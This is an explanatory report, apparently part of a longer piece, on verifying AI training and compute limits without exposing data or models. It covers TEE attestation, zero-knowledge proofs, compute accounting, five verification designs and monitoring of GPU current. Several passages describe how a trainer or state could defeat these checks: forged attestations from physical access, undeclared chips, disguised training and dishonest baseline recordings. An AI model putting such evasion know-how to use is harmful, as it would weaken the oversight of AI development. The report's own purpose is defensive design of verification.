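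Most attestations describe the software only as it was at the start, so they don't reveal whether someone later exploited a fault in it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, propose a monitor inside the TEE that checks the program's writes to memory and records whether anything except the requested operation could have changed the output. With the monitor, answering a request took on average 1.07 times as long for a simple decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. They have not applied the monitor to training.

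An attestation covers only one protected environment. The same machine can run a different program in a second protected environment, which the first cannot detect.

### When the trainer owns the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical possession of a machine could produce false attestations. An auditor may be unable to tell these from real ones, so they can rely on the evidence only as much as they trust whoever has access to the hardware.

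The makers of trusted hardware do not promise that their designs will protect against physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that the design assumes the company hosting the machine will not physically attack the chip, although AMD has begun to narrow this exception. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually hosts the machine and controls the software that manages it, so the design treats that company as trustworthy when it handles the hardware but not when it runs the software.

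This division makes sense for a customer who wants to keep data private from a cloud company. The company has many customers, little interest in any one customer's data and a reputation to lose. The division also suits an audit in which the hospital trains its model on rented machines, because the hospital could not tamper with the hardware without the cloud company's help.

A large AI developer that trains in its own data centre makes claims about its own training, gains if the auditor believes a false one, and has the physical access that chip makers assume nobody will abuse. It also has years to prepare. The systems that attest to training do not solve this problem. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, as do both papers by Chantasantitam and colleagues. Schnabl and colleagues include them but rely on the chip's memory encryption to stop them,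 which now looks optimistic.

Some researchers propose supplementing attestation with evidence of where the machine is and who is responsible for it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines attestation with assurance that the machine is in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, whichever company made the chips, and cites similar work by Intel on endorsements from a machine's owner. Such evidence would help against a thief or fraudster with a single machine at home. It would do little if the trainer owns the data centre, because the trainer would be endorsing its own machines.

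In those cases, someone other than the trainer has to guard the hardware. Locked cages, cameras and seals could work if the auditor or a neutral party controlled them, as in the neutral facilities researchers have proposed for reruns. The trainer would then have to allow outsiders in its data centre throughout the training run, or train the model elsewhere.

Another reply is to use chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that an audit can run on different makers' TEEs, so that each party can decide later which attestation to believe. This makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them. Suppose each of two TEEs has a 10% chance of failing, and the auditor accepts only results that both confirm. The chances are then

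$$\text{false result accepted: } 0.1^2 = 1\% \qquad \text{secrets exposed: } 1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

The 1% figure holds only if the failures are unrelated. A trainer that owns both machines might tamper with both. Two different processors would also give less protection than they appear to if both relied on NVIDIA's GPUs. For a training run, the trainer would have to pay for the computation twice and get exactly the same weights each time, which is possible across different hardware but slow.

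### Who can check the chip?

Gloria Z, who wrote her analysis during an AI governance fellowship, argues that the biggest problem is hardware auditability, meaning whether outsiders can check the chip itself. Anyone can read and rebuild published software, but almost nobody can examine a commercial chip's design, the factory that made it or the route it took to the data centre. Even if an inspector got into the factory, everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

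She considers the keys the hardest part. A few companies, such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, create the chips' keys or certify them. Anyone who controls that process could issue valid attestations for any software, even without a chip. A European regulator checking a hospital may be willing to trust these companies, but a government checking a rival state probably would not, especially if all the companies were based in that state.

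Her preferred answer is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the designs of security chips, and some open designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Experts from hostile countries could study such a design as they already study encryption methods. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and most of the chips that train AI models are not open. Makers could also distribute the keys among several parties, or derive a chip's identity from its tiny physical irregularities instead of from a key that the maker installs. Chips built to verify compliance with treaties could include such features from the start.

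Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic. She considers most known weaknesses fixable, and notes that companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to sell private AI services, which gives them a commercial reason to improve the technology. But she acknowledges that these companies gain little from protection against a hostile government. Commercial demand is therefore more likely to produce hardware good enough for checking a hospital than for verifying a treaty.

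### Compared with zero-knowledge proofs

The difference in cost is enormous. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge system that takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself, for logistic regression. Laminator's tests included a version of VGG-11, the same type of image classifier that researchers used to test Kaizen. Training it in a TEE, with ten passes through 11,852 pictures, took about five hours. At Kaizen's speed of 15 minutes for a batch of 16 images, a proof covering the same number of images would take

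$$\frac{10 \times 11{,}852}{16} \times 15 \text{ minutes} \approx 77 \text{ days}$$

The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ somewhat. A GPU in the TEE would widen the gap.

A trainer can produce a zero-knowledge proof on any computer, regardless of who owns it or whether an inspector has ever had access to it, and a false claim should still fail verification. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but can examine both. With a TEE, the auditor also has to trust a chip it cannot examine, the chip maker's keys and the people with access to the machine.

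A TEE is therefore the more practical choice for a hospital that rents its machines from a large cloud company, and the remaining risk seems acceptable. A zero-knowledge proof would be worth the extra computing time for a small model when the trainer owns the hardware and has a strong reason to lie. For a large model under the same conditions, neither method is adequate yet, because the proof is too slow and the attestation is too easy to doubt.

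Attestations can also lose their value after they are issued. When someone discovers a serious flaw in a type of chip, Gloria Z advises auditors to treat every machine without the fix as insecure from that moment. The operator of a service can install the fix and issue a new attestation the same day. But if the hospital's training run ended a year earlier, the hospital would have to repeat the training on a machine with the fix and arrive at exactly the same weights, which it could do only if it had made its training repeatable and still had all the patients' records.

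## How would limits on training compute be checked without exposing data or models?

Inspectors can estimate how much computation a training run used from the number of chips, how fast they worked and for how long, without reading the data or the weights. This makes a limit on training compute easier to verify without exposing private information than a rule about data. Researchers have published several designs for collecting the evidence, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. The limit is also ineffective unless inspectors can account for all large groups of chips, and recent models have needed fewer chips than many outsiders assumed.

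### Estimating compute from the chips

Regulating AI through chips and computation is called compute governance. Anyone can copy data or software in minutes, but chips are physical objects, which *Verification for International AI Governance* argues makes them easier to control. Outsiders can already count them fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of about 2 million NVIDIA H100s.

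To estimate the compute $C$ of a training run, we multiply the number of chips $N$ by their top speed $v$, the share of that speed they reach in practice $u$, and the running time $t$:

$$C = N \times v \times u \times t$$

An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a large run might reach 40% of that speed. A run on 25,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would then use

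$$25{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} = 7.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

This is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and just below California's of $10^{26}$.

An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run could still not know whether it exceeded California's threshold. The same chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the total to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$. If they used 16-bit numbers and reached only 30% of their top speed at that precision, the total would be $5.8 \times 10^{25}$.

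The trainer's description of the model provides a second estimate. Suppose the trainer declares a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data. At six operations per weight per token, training would take $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which leaves more than two thirds of the chips' work unexplained. The rest may have gone into experiments, failed runs or answering customers' questions, and the trainer would have to show which. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, calls this compute accounting. It requires accurately predicting how efficiently the chips should handle a given task and how much power they should draw, which the report lists as an open research problem.

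### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance benchmarks (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

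One outside estimate shows where the error can come from. Vladimir Nesov writes in an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips. He also revised his guesses about the number format, chip efficiency and the amount of data per weight, none of which he could observe.

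Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside for Anthropic. The figures are also self-reported, so a regulator would need a way to check them before relying on them.

The disclosure is also relevant to where a limit should be set. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer tests. McCandlish warns that a threshold of $10^{26}$ on its own would miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers, a threshold it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Epoch AI sees the opposite problem, which is that more and more models cross any fixed threshold, so regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

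Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so a compute threshold meant to cover every capable model has to fall over time. If the threshold is meant to cover only the few leading models, it has to rise, because spending on compute has also grown.

Other measures of progress would be harder to check privately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on a model's loss after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. An auditor would also need to run the model to measure its loss, or obtain a cryptographic proof of it, but can estimate compute without access to the model.

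### Chips that nobody declares

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that declared computing was used as claimed and rule out large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

The second part is hard even for a high limit. Running at 40% of top speed, about 8,000 H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year. Those chips have 0.4% of the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in a single quarter. About 800 H100s could reach a limit of $10^{25}$ in the same time. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might not cover a slow run near the lower limit.

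Inspections, satellite images, information from suppliers and financial audits can all help find undeclared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* plans for efficient training across several small data centres and rapid progress in algorithms, both of which would make the search harder.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the second of these look realistic. backslashN, who started the online discussion, considers it very bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute. Another participant concludes that secret projects are easier than some proposals assumed, so a pause in development could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He estimates that a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about $10^{26}$ operations with the newest methods. If he is right, a limit could still hold back the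 most capable models, at least until the methods improve again.

### Five designs

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes checking limits on training compute through logs kept by the chips. Each chip's built-in software occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The trainer keeps a training record that explains these fingerprints, and inspectors check it against the logs of randomly chosen chips. A small sample is enough because a large run leaves traces on thousands of chips. If a forbidden run used 25,000 of a country's million chips, inspecting 119 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

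Authorities would also have to track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could stockpile unregistered ones. Inspectors would not see the data, weights or settings during their visits. But the trainer must later prove that its training record is true, so the design needs a form of proof-of-learning that, unlike the original 2021 scheme, works against a dishonest trainer.

Baker and colleagues combine six kinds of evidence, each meant to be useful even if the others fail:

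- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The hardware would keep models, data and code confidential while checking them. The last three sources involve people, who may know secrets unrelated to the agreement, so the report recommends narrow, non-public channels for whistleblowers. Governments could set up these channels soon, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. According to the report, a determined state could probably get around the hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

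*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, proposes placing single-purpose devices in each data centre to produce evidence about the computations run there. A separate, jointly verified data centre would analyse that evidence. Inspectors would learn whether the computations followed the agreed rules without seeing the underlying data. Because the shared data centre would handle both sides' secrets, each side must be confident that the other cannot use it to spy.

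The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is working on equipment for existing data centres. Naci Cankaya, one of its researchers, describes the approach in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*:

1. Taps record the traffic between machines, as in the zero-knowledge proposal for frontier training, and inspectors receive only signed hashes of it.
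2. The company or government that runs the data centre (the operator) stores the recorded data itself.
3. Inspectors later pick random items from the record.
4. The operator loads the corresponding data into isolated computers, which repeat the work and compare the results with the hashes.
5. Only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the isolated computers.

The confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because separate devices repeat the security-critical calculations and cross-check the results. In return, the operator must accept cameras, guards or other monitoring of who enters the building and which equipment they handle.

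Cankaya does not expect the checks to prevent every violation. Governments usually want to keep their violations secret, so a moderate risk of exposure may be enough to deter them. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a violation, it is not worth attempting when the harm to the government from exposure would be more than ten times its gain from the violation.

This reasoning works only if inspectors can tell a violation from a malfunction, and telling them apart is also a difficulty for the zero-knowledge proposal. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until the cause is clear. Under this procedure, an innocent operator with unreliable equipment could have to disclose a good deal.

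A fifth approach builds the checks into the hardware. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that would be added to AI chips so that several countries could verify compliance without seeing one another's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, suggests such hardware could report how much compute a task used while keeping other details private.

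The hardware proposed by Petrie and colleagues could also enforce rules automatically, which would give whoever controls the rules a lot of power. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that can both verify and enforce. One precaution they suggest is requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

All five designs aim to keep weights, data and code from the inspectors. They differ in what the inspectors receive instead and in how much someone has to build:

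| Design | What inspectors receive | What someone has to build | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Fingerprints from sampled chips and evidence that the training record explains them | Secure chip logs, a chip register, a reliable proof-of-learning | Depends on updating or replacing chips |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Results from several kinds of devices, and information from staff and intelligence agencies | Secure chips, taps, sensors, small trusted computing sites | Staff programmes soon, hardware after much more research |
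| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Results of agreed checks | Single-purpose devices and a jointly verified data centre | A few years, or at most about five, of serious effort |
| *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* | Signed hashes and answers in an agreed format | Taps, isolated computers and guarded sites, using existing components where possible | Aims at weeks or months to deploy |
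| Petrie and colleagues | Assurance that the hardware enforced or checked a rule | New security hardware for AI chips | Probably years, because new hardware takes that long |

The timescales are not directly comparable. MIRI's target covers installing a system once the design is ready, and Cankaya still describes the design as a working draft. The Oxford estimate also includes time for research and political preparation. Under that estimate, rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

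Equipment that fits existing chips has a clear advantage if an agreement is urgent. Manufacturers ship huge numbers of chips every quarter, and those without built-in verification would later need to be replaced or monitored from outside. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has shown that a complete system can meet that target.

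Cankaya's design is also still changing. He has since written that he underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be useful. These proofs might remove the need for the isolated computers, which are cumbersome to secure. He also sees promise in ways of collecting evidence that are less intrusive than network taps.

### A simpler check for cooperative companies

These designs assume that the two sides may be rival states. If a company and its auditor can rely on domestic law, they could begin with ordinary record-keeping. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing in GPU-hours, along with who ran each job, when, and on which data. The company would then publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much compute went to research on more capable models and how much to serving customers or other work.

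An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not advancing its models' capabilities. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of all compute when the company slows development. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when the company is under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

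This method could start much sooner than one that needs new chips, but the auditor would have to examine internal records, which may describe the company's research plans. Auditors under confidentiality agreements can examine such records, but inspectors from a rival state probably could not. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its compute and says it plans to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

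### Measuring the electric current

Sensors outside a chip could show what kind of work it is doing without giving inspectors access to its software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that measures the current in a cable without being connected to it. The recordings cover 23.4 hours of GPU current during idling, training, and inference (running a finished model).

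The test permitted inference and idling but prohibited training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during permitted work only, so he didn't need examples of prohibited work. He then used the model to flag unusual short stretches, or windows, of the recording. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training he had disguised.

He also tested it as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes of prohibited training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

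These are strong results for such a simple measurement, but a large data centre is a much harder setting. If every GPU had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, 25,000 GPUs would produce

$$\frac{25{,}000}{8.8} \approx 2{,}800$$

false alarms per hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by looking for patterns across many GPUs, because a large training run uses thousands of them at once. Someone would have to test whether this works, since errors on different machines may have a common cause. The rate itself is also very uncertain, because it rests on a single alarm.

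The method depends on complete and honest recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97% of later idle time, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. A dishonest recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore need evidence, independent of the operator, of what the chips were doing when the recordings were made.

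Measurements of electric current contain no text, images or weights in readable form. But detailed power measurements can leak information about them through a side channel, so an operator with valuable secrets would want limits on what inspectors record and keep. The method can distinguish training from other work but not a small permitted run from a large forbidden one, so inspectors enforcing a compute limit would also need an estimate of the total compute used.

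### Whether to verify training from the start

In 2026, researchers discussed whether inspectors should start by verifying only inference, or verify training as well. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre only ran approved models, they could rule out training there without seeing anyone's training data.

One participant in the discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the version of Cankaya's design posted for comment, favours verifying inference first. Inference is easier to check than training because it leaves the weights unchanged. Inspectors would audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

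*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supports a similar approach for an urgent agreement. It describes restrictions that would interfere with training but still allow inference, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that newly trained weights are lost. The post estimates it might take about a year to put them in place. Developing training methods that work despite the restrictions would then probably take at least another year, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. Governments could use these two years to prepare better verification.

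The argument for including training from the start is that inference checks can support a ban on training but not a rule that permits it under conditions, such as a limit on compute or a requirement to use approved data. One of Cankaya's examples of possible treaty rules is of this conditional kind, and would require developers to commit to their checkpoints and training data during training. Auditing the finished model would not be enough to enforce such a rule, because audits cannot reliably show which data the model was trained on.

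Training and inference also overlap. Reinforcement learning consists partly of inference, because the model learns from its own answers. Companies may also train on the answers their models give to customers. Dean and Larsen want companies to record in every inference log entry whether the output is used for training. Their example company spends 2% of its compute on inference that is used this way.

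The estimate of a year of extra time may also be optimistic. It assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for new training methods, but McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

For a short emergency halt, checking inference first seems better, because inspectors could start sooner and would see fewer secrets. A lasting agreement that permits some training would also need checks on training. If the first system recorded evidence about every computation, as Cankaya proposes, governments could add those checks without replacing it, though collecting that much evidence creates its own risk.

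### Could governments use the same tools for surveillance?

Several readers of Gloria Z's analysis of trusted hardware objected that monitoring designed to protect privacy may end up destroying it. One compared it with systems that are supposed to keep children off the internet. This reader argued that people who sincerely want to preserve privacy will be outnumbered by agencies that want to watch everyone, and that a small change can turn a system that protects privacy into one used for surveillance. Another argued that companies have long used trusted hardware against their own users, for example to control how they use the films and music they have bought.

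A reply in the same discussion points out that people already share personal information with AI companies and have little protection if a company misuses it. A service running in a TEE can offer stronger protection, because users can check that the company cannot read their conversations. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst possible outcomes of AI governance. But she doubts that verification has to cause it, since inspectors could confirm that a service applies the required safety filters without collecting what users write.

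One participant in the same discussion hopes that every new high-end AI chip will eventually run only approved software, much as iPhones run only approved apps. This would make a limit on training easier to enforce, but critics worry because whoever approved the software could also forbid programs for political reasons.

The objection is stronger against some designs than others. Counting chips or measuring the current in a data centre reveals almost nothing about individual users. Cankaya's system would ideally record the text entering and leaving the models. Inspectors would receive only hashes, but the operator would have to store users' conversations, which it might otherwise have deleted, for as long as inspectors might ask about them. A court order or a new law could later open this archive for other purposes, or someone could steal it.

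*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a technical answer to part of the objection. The monitor and the monitored party sign a plan that states what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) then carries out the plan and does not evaluate any question outside it. Both parties must sign again to change the plan.

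This would prevent one side from secretly expanding the monitoring, as long as the TEE's attestation is trustworthy. But a government could still legally require a company to sign a broader plan, and users might have no say if the company signs for them. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting verification to very large computing projects, which would exempt personal devices and small data centres. That would protect people who run AI on their own machines, but most users' conversations pass through the large data centres that inspectors would monitor.
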